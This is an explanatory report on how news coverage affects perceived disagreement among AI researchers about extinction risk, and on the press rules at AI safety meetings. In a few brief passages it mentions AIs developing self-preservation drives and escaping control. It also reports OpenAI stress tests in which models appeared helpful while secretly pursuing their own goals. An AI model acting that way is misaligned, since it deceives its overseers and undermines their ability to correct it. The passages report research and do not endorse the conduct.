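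Each team has criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own. The London team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed are about 4% of the people invited. Because most people invited to either survey did not respond, neither sample necessarily represents the field.

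No single worry reached 11% in the London survey, so researchers disagree about priorities more than a debate between two camps would suggest. Many also see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which 41% did. They are awkward sources for a reporter who needs someone to argue for one side.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

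*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind different estimates of existential risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. "Expert" is a loose term here, since a year of professional experience in machine learning was enough to qualify.

Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, whereas academics averaged 2.9. This is a large difference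 on a factual question, although the sample included no more than about ten safety researchers.

Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field's abstract gives 78%). Most academics and most industry staff agreed. But 43% thought such risks were overstated. The two shares add to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both statements. These people think the public worries too much about catastrophe but that researchers should still worry about it. They don't belong in either camp, and a newspaper could quote one of them accurately in support of either side.

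Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. People who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation may also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field also had each respondent read a short text. Most of the texts were about the dangers of AI, but respondents' opinions barely changed.

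### Forecasters who talked and still disagreed

If misleading quotes were the main reason for disagreement, a long conversation should resolve much of it. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing this in April and May 2023, when it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. It reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were all experts on relevant subjects, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

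The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its position much after hearing the other's arguments. Dylan Matthews, who wrote the article, concluded that the disagreement came from the participants' different worldviews, including their views on which side had to prove its case, and not from a lack of information or exposure to other views. The team later published the work in the journal Risk Analysis, under a title that includes the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration" (Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*).

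We can infer little about AI researchers in general from the size of the gap, because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed and many of the sceptics weren't AI researchers. The lack of movement in participants' views is more informative, because they could ask each other what they meant, with no reporter choosing the quotes.

However, this doesn't refute Tegmark's claim about overestimated disagreement, because a conversation could correct the overestimate without changing anyone's own view. In a better test, each group would have guessed the other's estimates before and after they talked.

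*Why They Disagree* (2025), which classifies the roots of disputes about existential risk, points to a similar source of disagreement. About 40% of these roots were differences over cause and effect, 26% were differences in forecasts, and only 11% were value judgements. So people who disagree about extinction mostly want the same things but expect different events, which readers can easily miss when an article presents them as two hostile tribes.

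### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is a harder case. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms such as discrimination, mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Many people who worked on AI policy criticized the letter, and the press covered the argument widely.

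*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that it is wrong to divide the AI debate into two camps. Both groups want companies to take more responsibility and worry that competition makes companies careless. Many people combine views from each side or fit neither. The essay also says that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, but it does not measure this.

Other parts of the essay suggest that the split is real. It says the two groups differ mainly over how likely uncontrollable AI systems are. Safety researchers generally think someone will eventually be able to build them, while ethics researchers consider the risk negligible for the foreseeable future. If one side is right, the other is wasting money or ignoring a disaster, so they also disagree about funding and regulation.

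The groups also come from different academic disciplines, and many members of each had never talked seriously with members of the other. When safety researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI, some felt interrogated. Each side also had grievances that didn't depend on the press. Companies had fired some people for raising ethical problems, and some ethics researchers had said that safety concerns were rooted in racism or eugenics. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* withholds the names of the people who helped with it and some of its references because the subject was so sensitive, which suggests that the quarrel existed outside newspapers too.

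Signs of the split appeared years earlier. Conitzer (2017), in *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality*, described a conference in California that January where the discussion moved between job losses and whether superintelligent machines should be conscious. This mixture, Conitzer wrote, "does not sit well with everyone". Conitzer doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon but wanted the people who worried about it to be included in the discussion.

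Because of this separation, the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have missed many people on one side of the dispute. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out the two leading conferences on AI and ethics.

But neither side speaks for most AI researchers. In the London survey, 4.5% named bias as their greatest worry and 3.4% named existential risk, so fewer than one in twelve chose the issue most closely associated with either camp. The two communities do disagree, but a reporter who presents them as the two halves of AI research would mislead readers about the other researchers.

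### Opinion in late 2026

All of these surveys predate the warnings of September 2026. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

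In 2023, between two-fifths and half of researchers already gave a figure of at least 10%, so that estimate was not extreme. But the 2023 survey included disempowerment and mostly set no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years, which makes his 10% considerably more pessimistic than a 10% in the survey. All three men also work on AI safety and chose to speak up, so their agreement is little evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. At a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50% before anyone had spoken, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

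A survey reported in November 2026 is better evidence of a wider change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion has probably shifted towards caution, but the two figures can't show by how much, because the 2023 survey asked researchers which pace would make them most optimistic and didn't offer stopping as an answer.

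## What reported disagreement does to readers and researchers

People who say that the press inflames the AI debate may mean that readers become more worried about AI, that readers think experts disagree more than they do, that the camps come to dislike each other, or that researchers change their behaviour, such as by refusing to work together or to speak to reporters. Any of these can happen without the others. The posts by Coxon and Hubinger in September 2026, for example, frightened many people while showing them several experts who agreed. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on worry, perceived disagreement and dislike, though mostly on topics other than AI. There is much less evidence on researchers' behaviour.

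### Worry about AI

A common complaint about extinction headlines is that they distract people from harms already happening, and some AI experts share it. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Tegmark and Bostrom have "wonderful stories" about advanced AI going wrong. The interviewee thought the stories made the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere.

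Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats, a second read five about present harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

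Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some effects will look real by chance, so the last column shows which ones remained statistically significant after adjusting for this.

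| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Survived adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
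| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Extinction headlines made people a little more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If anything, they made people think AI more capable of immediate harm too. The one result that supported the critics, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new participants. In that last experiment, every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

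This is good evidence against the claim that stories about extinction crowd out readers' concern about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't show whether such stories divert research money or politicians' time, which some critics care about more. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The experiments also don't test Tegmark's complaint, because each participant read only one kind of headline and never saw a worrier set against a sceptic.

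Some campaigners doubt that stories about extinction do much to help their own cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a frightening headline may raise the concern a reader reports in a survey without changing much else.

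People's worry can also change without press coverage. After the public discussion at Harvard, 96% of the audience members who answered both surveys agreed at least somewhat that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that self-described experts were the one group whose estimates moved only downwards. This may be chance, because there were few of them, or the experts may have already heard the frightening arguments but not the replies.

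### How divided the experts seem

Testing Tegmark's claim requires a different kind of experiment, in which all participants learn what a whole group of experts thinks and some also read quotes from experts at opposite ends of the range of opinion. Koehler (2016) reports several such experiments in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* False balance means giving two positions equal space when expert support for them is unequal.

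Koehler's first experiment used film critics. For each of ten unnamed films, participants saw a table showing how many critics had given the film positive, mixed or negative reviews. Five of the films had mostly good reviews and five had divided the critics. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and Koehler told them he had chosen the excerpts this way. Others read two excerpts from typical reviews. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100.

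The extreme excerpts barely affected those estimates. In the first version of the experiment, people who had read them gave the good films an average of 88.4, against 90.0 from people who had seen only the table. But Koehler's choice of which two critics to quote strongly affected how united the whole group seemed. In a later version, he asked how much the critics had agreed with one another. The average agreement rating was 2.5 among people who had read the extreme excerpts, 3.6 among those who had seen only the table, and 4.5 among those who had read typical excerpts. A reporter deciding whether to quote typical or extreme members of two camps faces much the same choice.

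Koehler then repeated the test with 393 people and a real panel of leading economists. Each participant saw one statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, were uncertain and disagreed. Two of the four statements had wide support. For instance, 93% of the economists agreed, and 2% disagreed, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The other two statements split the panel. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed.

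Reading one comment from each side made the economists seem clearly less united on the statements with wide support, even though the percentages were on the same screen. It also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement on those statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the statements that divided the panel.

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk in the 2023 survey look divided, more like economists' views on the minimum wage than their views on a carbon tax. An article that quotes one worried person and one sceptic may therefore not make the field look much more split than it is. This kind of pairing is more likely to mislead where most researchers agree, for example that safety research deserves a higher priority. Quoting one supporter and one opponent of that view could make a clear majority look like an even split.

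However, in the economics experiment Koehler asked what share of experts agreed, whereas Tegmark was concerned with how far apart the two sides are. A reader could know that the field is evenly split and still wrongly believe that one half expects catastrophe next year and the other half dismisses the idea entirely.

The earlier experiments Koehler reviews had mixed results. People who read falsely balanced articles about vaccines and autism thought that experts disagreed more and were less certain. In another experiment, adding a comment from an expert who disagreed had no reliable effect, but describing studies with opposite results did. In a third, conflicting news articles made one scientific issue seem more uncertain and another seem less uncertain.

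Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment in which the quoted experts disagree about AI. The closest is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for AI. Reports of disagreement may not have an equal and opposite effect.

There is also little evidence on whether reported disagreement makes people trust AI researchers less. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research has unintended consequences. People's choice of news predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of the other two groups. The news may have little influence on trust in AI scientists,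 or all outlets may cover them in roughly the same way, in which case comparing the outlets' audiences wouldn't reveal any influence.

### Whether reporting the numbers helps

The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a reporter quotes both sides but also tells readers where most experts stand. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR had recommended something like it by 2014. Koehler's experiments were a hard test of this remedy, because every participant saw the exact numbers and the quotes still distorted their impression. But the experiments can't show whether the numbers reduced the distortion, because no group read the quotes without them.

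In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found clearer benefits from highlighting expert agreement. Reading the view of someone who rejected the consensus made people think fewer experts supported it, even when the consensus view appeared alongside, and whether or not the dissenter was an expert. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* explains that a statement emphasising the broad agreement among experts reduced the weight readers gave to the deniers. Other experiments that Koehler cites also found that such statements weaken the effect of false balance, although vague ones, such as a note that an expert holds a minority view, don't remove it entirely. In one experiment, figures on expert agreement worked better with a photograph of one or more scientists representing the majority.

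Koehler suggests that numbers don't fully correct readers' misunderstanding, partly because people don't sufficiently discount an example they know is unusual. In an older study he cites, people who watched or read an interview with a cruel prison guard still judged other guards by him, even though they knew the researchers had picked him for his cruelty. So a reporter who quotes the two most extreme researchers and adds that most of their colleagues fall in between can expect to prevent only some of the misunderstanding. Quoting more people, roughly in proportion to how common their views are, might work better, and Koehler proposes an experiment along those lines.

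Reporting the numbers is also harder for AI than for climate change, because no single figure sums up what AI researchers think. The 5% from the 2023 survey and the 3.4% from the London survey are responses to different questions, so a reporter who gave either figure would have to explain the question too, and few news articles have room for that.

The method's name is also slightly misleading here. Climate scientists' agreement rests on a large body of measurements, so counting the scientists who agree is a fair guide to the evidence. Estimates of extinction risk have no such basis, so a count of AI researchers is mostly evidence of what they believe. It can correct a false impression of how divided they are, but it can't show which of them are right.

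### Dislike between camps

The best experiment on hostility concerns American voters. In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) gave 1,587 people one of three articles, each presented as coming from USA Today. One described the electorate as deeply divided, another described it as mostly moderate, and the third was about a television programme. Like real coverage, the article about division portrayed voters as far apart, rude about the other side and unwilling to compromise.

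Compared with people who read about moderate voters, those who read about division thought that typical Democrats and Republicans were about 3.6% further apart on policy, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06). They also rated the opposing party's supporters 3.6 degrees lower on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", listed more things they disliked about that party, and were slightly less comfortable with having friends from it. These effects are small, but each participant read only one article, and readers outside the study see many.

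Readers' own positions on the issues became 4.5% less extreme, which is evidence against the idea that such coverage drives people apart. In a follow-up experiment, people reacted badly even to the hostile supporter of their own party, though much less badly than to the opponent. Levendusky and Malhotra think readers saw both as examples of how not to behave. They acknowledge that another researcher, Ahler, found the opposite, that people who learned of a divided electorate became more extreme. They think his result differed because he presented the division as bare figures and surveyed people who had volunteered for political surveys.

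If AI researchers react as these voters did, coverage of their quarrels could bring their opinions slightly closer together while making them like each other less. The comparison is loose, because voters were judging millions of strangers, whereas AI researchers can read each other's papers and often know each other. The article also combined wide disagreement with bad manners, so the experiment can't show which caused the dislike. Tegmark's complaint is about exaggerated disagreement, but if rudeness caused most of the dislike, reporters could do much of the same harm even when they describe everyone's views accurately.

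The effect of incivility also depends on who is being rude. In an experiment by Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues, incivility on a channel that favours the viewer's own party made partisans less polarised, while incivility on the other party's channel made them more polarised. Something similar happened on a small scale when Hoes announced her results on social media, writing that people prioritise present threats "over sci-fi doom". In a LessWrong post titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes existential risk seriously accepted the finding but called the wording, which was Hoes's own and not a reporter's, "beyond obnoxious".

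Nobody appears to have measured whether press reports worsen relations among AI researchers, so the claim that bad coverage does so rests on anecdotes and on studies of other groups. An experiment to test it would not be hard to design. Someone could send a few hundred AI researchers either a news article about a feud or an article on the same dispute that reports the full range of opinion. They would then guess the other camp's average estimate and say how willing they would be to write a paper with one of its members.

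### How scientists get on with reporters

Hans Peter Peters of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich directed a survey of 1,354 researchers in the US, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, which the journal Science published in 2008. *Scientists and the Mass Media* (2008) reports that, of those who had dealt with the media in the previous three years, 46% said the contact had been mostly good for their careers and 3% said it had been mostly bad. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where one of Peters's co-authors taught, reports that 57% were mostly pleased with their latest media appearance and 6% were unhappy.

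These figures are less positive than they first seem. As National Geographic's *Scientists heart journalists?* points out, it would be just as accurate to say that 54% of the scientists were less than positive about the effect on their careers. Scientists with bad experiences may also have stopped giving interviews, so the survey wouldn't have counted them. Still, few of the scientists who were talking to reporters felt harmed by it. The respondents were epidemiologists and stem cell researchers, and stem cell research was controversial at the time.

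The survey also found that scientists may believe science coverage in general is faulty without thinking the same of coverage of their own work, according to Live Science's *Do Scientists and Journalists Get Along?*. Complaints about the press may therefore reflect its reputation more than the complainant's own experience. A scientist who distrusts science news in general should also hesitate to judge a rival by a newspaper quote, so researchers may be harder to mislead than Tegmark assumes.

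Scientists and journalists clash partly because they have different ideas of accuracy. Peters told Physics World that scientists fear losing control of their knowledge, and that many ask to check articles before publication, which journalists resist to stay independent.

Comparable figures for AI researchers don't seem to exist. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American AI scientists whether they had given interviews to journalists about AI in the past three years and which topics they mentioned, but not how they felt about the results. O’Donovan and colleagues found that 5.1% of AI researchers named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. Some clearly meant public discussion, including one who complained that people either "overhype it or else see it as an evil in and of itself". But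 the category also covers companies' exaggerated promises, and the survey had no question about reporters.

*Talking to journalists*, a personal essay, gives the most direct account of how people deal with the press. Its writer, whom reporters often interview about AI, including surveys of AI researchers, says that people around them commonly regard journalists as dangerous and talk to them only to publicise something specific, as far off the record as they can. The writer instead speaks freely, and after talking to "maybe hundreds of journalists" can recall about two cases of unfair or unfriendly coverage.

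The essay offers several explanations for the difference. Other people may regard an imperfect summary as a lie, or may be less willing to accept a small risk of a hostile article. Journalists may sense when someone treats them as an enemy and become more suspicious. The writer doesn't know which explanation is right and won't recommend the same approach to others. Both one person's good luck and the bad experiences that circulate as warnings are weak evidence.

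If cautious researchers do avoid reporters, they may worsen the problem they are trying to escape. Suppose five worriers rate their worry at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and five sceptics rate theirs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A reporter who picks one person at random from each side will find them 4 points apart on average. If the three most moderate people on each side stop talking to reporters, the average gap rises to 7, even though the reporter still chooses at random and quotes everyone fairly. Nobody has checked whether moderate researchers really are the most likely to refuse.

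## Press rules at AI safety meetings, from exclusion to open access

Barring reporters from a meeting keeps more out of the news than one researcher refusing interviews, because it covers everyone's remarks, at least until the guests talk afterwards. Since 2015, organisers of AI meetings have also tried publishing the speeches but closing the discussion, putting reporters in a separate building, and inviting only reporters.

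### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute set the most restrictive rules for its conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no media and promised what it called "Chatham House Rules", meaning that nobody would share anyone's talks or statements without permission.

The actual Chatham House Rule would have let guests repeat a remark without naming the speaker. Under the institute's stricter rule, they needed the speaker's permission even for that. This mattered because some guests, such as Musk and the writer Sam Harris, could reach a large audience without a reporter's help.

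The institute was in one way more open than the Chatham House Rule allows, because it published the names of those who attended. Its account of the meeting, dated October 2015, has a full programme, a list of participants with biographies, and a group photograph captioned with 79 names, including the founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, economists, lawyers and some of the people most worried about AI, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The account also links to slides from 13 of the 17 talks. It has none for Musk or Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who may not have used any.

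Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Bostrom, Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped to fund the conference. Ten weeks earlier Musk had described work on AI as "summoning the demon", so a reporter in the room would probably have quoted him rather than the other three.

Guests could still give interviews about their own views under the rule. Selman and Viktoriya Krakovna, a local organiser, both spoke to Popular Science that month for the article that made the institute sound less worried than it was. The institute also wanted people to read the open letter and the list of research priorities that went with the conference. Keeping reporters out of the meeting did not prevent CNET and the BBC from misdescribing the letter in their headlines.

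### Dumfries House, 2026

King Charles III held a meeting on AI on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. The organisers didn't announce it at first. According to Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, the news site Politico learned of the plans from two anonymous sources. Only one of them named guests: Hassabis, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Benanti declined to comment, Nvidia didn't reply, and DeepMind would not discuss Hassabis's movements.

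Huang and Hassabis did attend, so the anonymous source was at least mostly right. A royal official who spoke to Politico on the record was less accurate. The official said that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", but in his opening speech the King called the development of AI "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

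Buckingham Palace shared parts of the King's speech with the press before he gave it. *King Charles to tell AI leaders...* (Stanciuc, 2026) could therefore quote several of his sentences that morning, even though the meeting it described was private and had no public agenda.

This is nearly the reverse of an embargo, under which reporters would have heard the whole discussion before publishing anything. If Dana Ortiz, the invented researcher at Northlake AI, admitted on Monday that her company's safety tests were late, a reporter under an embargo would still be there on Tuesday when she explained that the release was on hold until the tests were done. An embargo gives reporters time to learn what a speaker meant, though they still choose which quotes to use. At Dumfries House, reporters had the King's most quotable lines but no access to the discussion in which guests might have answered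 them.

The palace later published the whole speech, which let reporters quote it without being there. An early Associated Press story, datelined London and carried in BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026), cites "a transcript of his opening remarks". The agency's later version, in ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), adds "then" to the sentence about control, and readers can check the palace's text to see which wording is right.

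However, a full text did not prevent an out-of-context quote. *We will not lose control of our destiny*, one of the two headlines on an article by Stan (2026), sounds like a promise from the King to the AI companies. But he had told the companies that people "are anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny". The article opens with the complete sentence, so the headline would mislead only readers who stopped there.

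Some of the guests' views also reached the public. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence was a few years away, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called for joint work on safety. In a speech after the King's, Huang said that a company with an unsafe product should "hold it back and keep engineering". He had criticised calls for a slowdown, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just written that the industry might need one. The public could therefore see that the companies disagreed about slowing down, but not whether anyone had argued with Huang after the speeches or changed his mind.

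The talks continued in private through the autumn. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international questions, facilitated both the meeting and what it calls "further confidential discussions". *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the foundation's notice for an earlier conference, gives its usual terms. Under the "Ditchley Rule", guests may use the substance of what they hear, in or outside the formal sessions, but may never disclose who said it. The wording is close to the Chatham House Rule but doesn't mention keeping the guest list secret. The foundation has described the talks after Dumfries House only as confidential, which could mean stricter terms.

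On 4 December the foundation published ten principles. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans to always control it, and developers to address "potential existential risks", though the headline omits "potential". Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) adds that the principles call for "prudence at the frontier" but are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

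Huang and Amodei could probably both agree to prudence. The finished text doesn't show whether the companies settled their disagreement about slowing down or chose wording that avoided it, or who wanted which principle. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, D'Cruz (2026), writing on behalf of the King's Foundation, thanks everyone who attended and contributed but doesn't name any of them.

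### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government let reporters come to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, but kept them away from most of it. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), about 100 guests attended, while journalists from around the world worked in a media centre in a different building. They got a few short interviews and some off-the-record question-and-answer sessions. UKTN, a technology news site with staff in the media centre, describes a warning that security or police might challenge anyone who left it without permission and a government chaperone. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to those at an event run by the Chinese state.

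At the end of the first day, the organisers had the chairs of the closed roundtables describe the discussions in a livestream. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives written summaries, published the same day, of key points that the organisers had discussed with each chair. Reporters therefore had the topics and the chairs' view of the discussion, but not anyone's exact words.

The chairs mostly described common ground. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that Michelle Donelan, the technology minister, described a consensus that trusted outside organisations should test for risks. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said her group had discussed the need for "epistemic modesty" because so much about AI is uncertain. She also said the members would publish a list of open research questions.

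Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, attended the same roundtables and gave reporters a much livelier account. She said the companies were telling attendees, "we're making products that we do not exactly know what they're doing". Their presentations of their own safety policies sounded nice, she said, but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She added that many of the researchers, campaigners and officials present were telling the companies this was not good enough.

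Van Huffelen's provocative remarks came from a meeting that no reporter attended. She named no company, and no transcript exists, so readers can't tell whether the line about products is a fair summary, an unrepresentative remark from one executive, or her own exaggeration. A reporter in the room could have written down who said it and what came next. Because the meeting was closed, guests chose the quotes instead of reporters, and they had their own reasons for choosing. Van Huffelen, for instance, wanted regulation "as fast as we can".

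A reporter's impression of how united the summit was therefore depended on whom they listened to afterwards. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, gave a brief account that fits both versions, saying that the roundtables had included a range of opinions and that some people had asked the companies "tough questions".

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement about the risks of advanced AI. AI companies also made a non-binding agreement to submit new models for independent safety tests. UKTN pointed out that the declaration mentioned transparency four times.

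The Ditchley Foundation says that it worked with Berkeley before the summit to bring leading AI researchers and Chinese participants together for another private discussion. China's signature was one of the summit's main achievements, and this meeting, which most newspaper readers never heard of, may have laid some of the groundwork for it.

### A workshop for reporters

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, took almost the opposite approach in Washington on 17 November 2025. It and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism held a workshop where the only guests, apart from the speakers, were journalists. The organisers said in FAR.AI's *Journalism Workshop* (2025) that they wanted to give journalists accurate information and direct access to researchers, companies and policy experts, and to help them find more sources.

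Everything on the schedule was on background unless a speaker chose to go on the record. Each speaker had to tell the audience which terms applied before starting. During meals and breaks, the speaker and the journalist were both responsible for confirming the terms. These rules are more precise than the usual promise of confidentiality, and they cover breaks, when people are most likely to forget they are talking to a reporter.

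The default terms kept speakers' names out of headlines, but they also meant that readers could not look up what else a speaker had said or ask what the speaker stood to gain. A reporter could still pick the most alarming sentence of the day, and might find that easier when nobody could complain of being personally misrepresented.

The anonymity might not have lasted, because the organisers published the speakers' names. Evan Hubinger was the only speaker listed from Anthropic, so anyone who read a remark from "an Anthropic researcher at the workshop" could have guessed it was his. Reporters and speakers would have needed to agree on a vaguer description. Hubinger made his best-known remark, the post about extinction, under his own name ten months later.

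FAR.AI also published its own account of the day, *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025), which names the speakers and summarises what each said. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, spoke about why experts disagree so much over when advanced AI will arrive, which is close to the explanation Tegmark thought newspaper readers were missing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described tests in which AI models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing goals of their own, but emphasised that these were stress tests, not typical use. FAR.AI kept that caveat in its summary and promised to post recordings of some on-the-record sessions.

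### The Curve

The Curve, the Berkeley conference where Casey Newton and Jack Clark each found material for a public argument, lets press rules vary by session. Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* sets out the terms for October 2026. Journalists are welcome whether or not they plan to write about the event. They apply through the same process as everyone else and wear a press badge by default.

The organisers record some sessions and post the videos. They leave others unrecorded, and hold some under the Chatham House Rule in a separate track meant to let speakers "go beyond their public positions". This seems sensible, because speakers can choose between being quoted and thinking aloud. Anyone can check a quote from a recorded session, while a reporter in the separate track may learn what insiders think but can't name who said it.

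The conference is still not open to the public. People attend by invitation, and the organisers choose them for a mix of views, expertise and influence. The organisers could turn away a reporter known for hostile articles without announcing a ban. The 2026 speaker list suggests, however, that they weren't trying to avoid scrutiny or controversy. It included Newton, the Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck and several other journalists, as well as Clark, whose talk the year before had provoked the White House's AI adviser.

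Press badges also identify only some of the people who might publish what they hear. Eli Pariser, who wrote a book on how the internet filters information, went to the 2025 conference and wrote a long account of it for other people in his field. The Golden Gate Institute's newsletter reprinted it as *What I Saw Around The Curve*. About 350 people attended, and Pariser joked that it was hard to throw a rock without hitting somebody with a large newsletter following. A rule for reporters alone would have missed most of these people, but rules attached to a session apply to everyone in it.

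Pariser warned readers that some of his sourcing was vague because some sessions had been off the record. For example, an unnamed "senior lab official" said that AI was writing 90% of the code at one leading company. Another unnamed person said that this was misleading, because the companies' programming work is unusually easy to specify and they know best how to adapt their own models to it. Without names, readers can't judge which of the two was better placed to know.

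Pariser's account is more useful where it could use names, and much of that part is about agreement. One session brought together Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will adopt slowly, and *AI 2027*'s lead author, whose scenario has AI soon beginning to improve itself. The organisers had asked what they agreed on. Both thought that AI might advance rapidly in the short term, and that there was a large gap between progress in the laboratory and use outside it. They still disagreed about self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was far off, if it happened at all. Pariser concluded that people often think Kapoor expects slower progress than he does.

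Tegmark blamed the press for this kind of misunderstanding, but Pariser corrected this one by going to the conference and publishing what he heard. If the session had followed the Puerto Rico rule, Pariser would have needed permission from both men before telling anyone.

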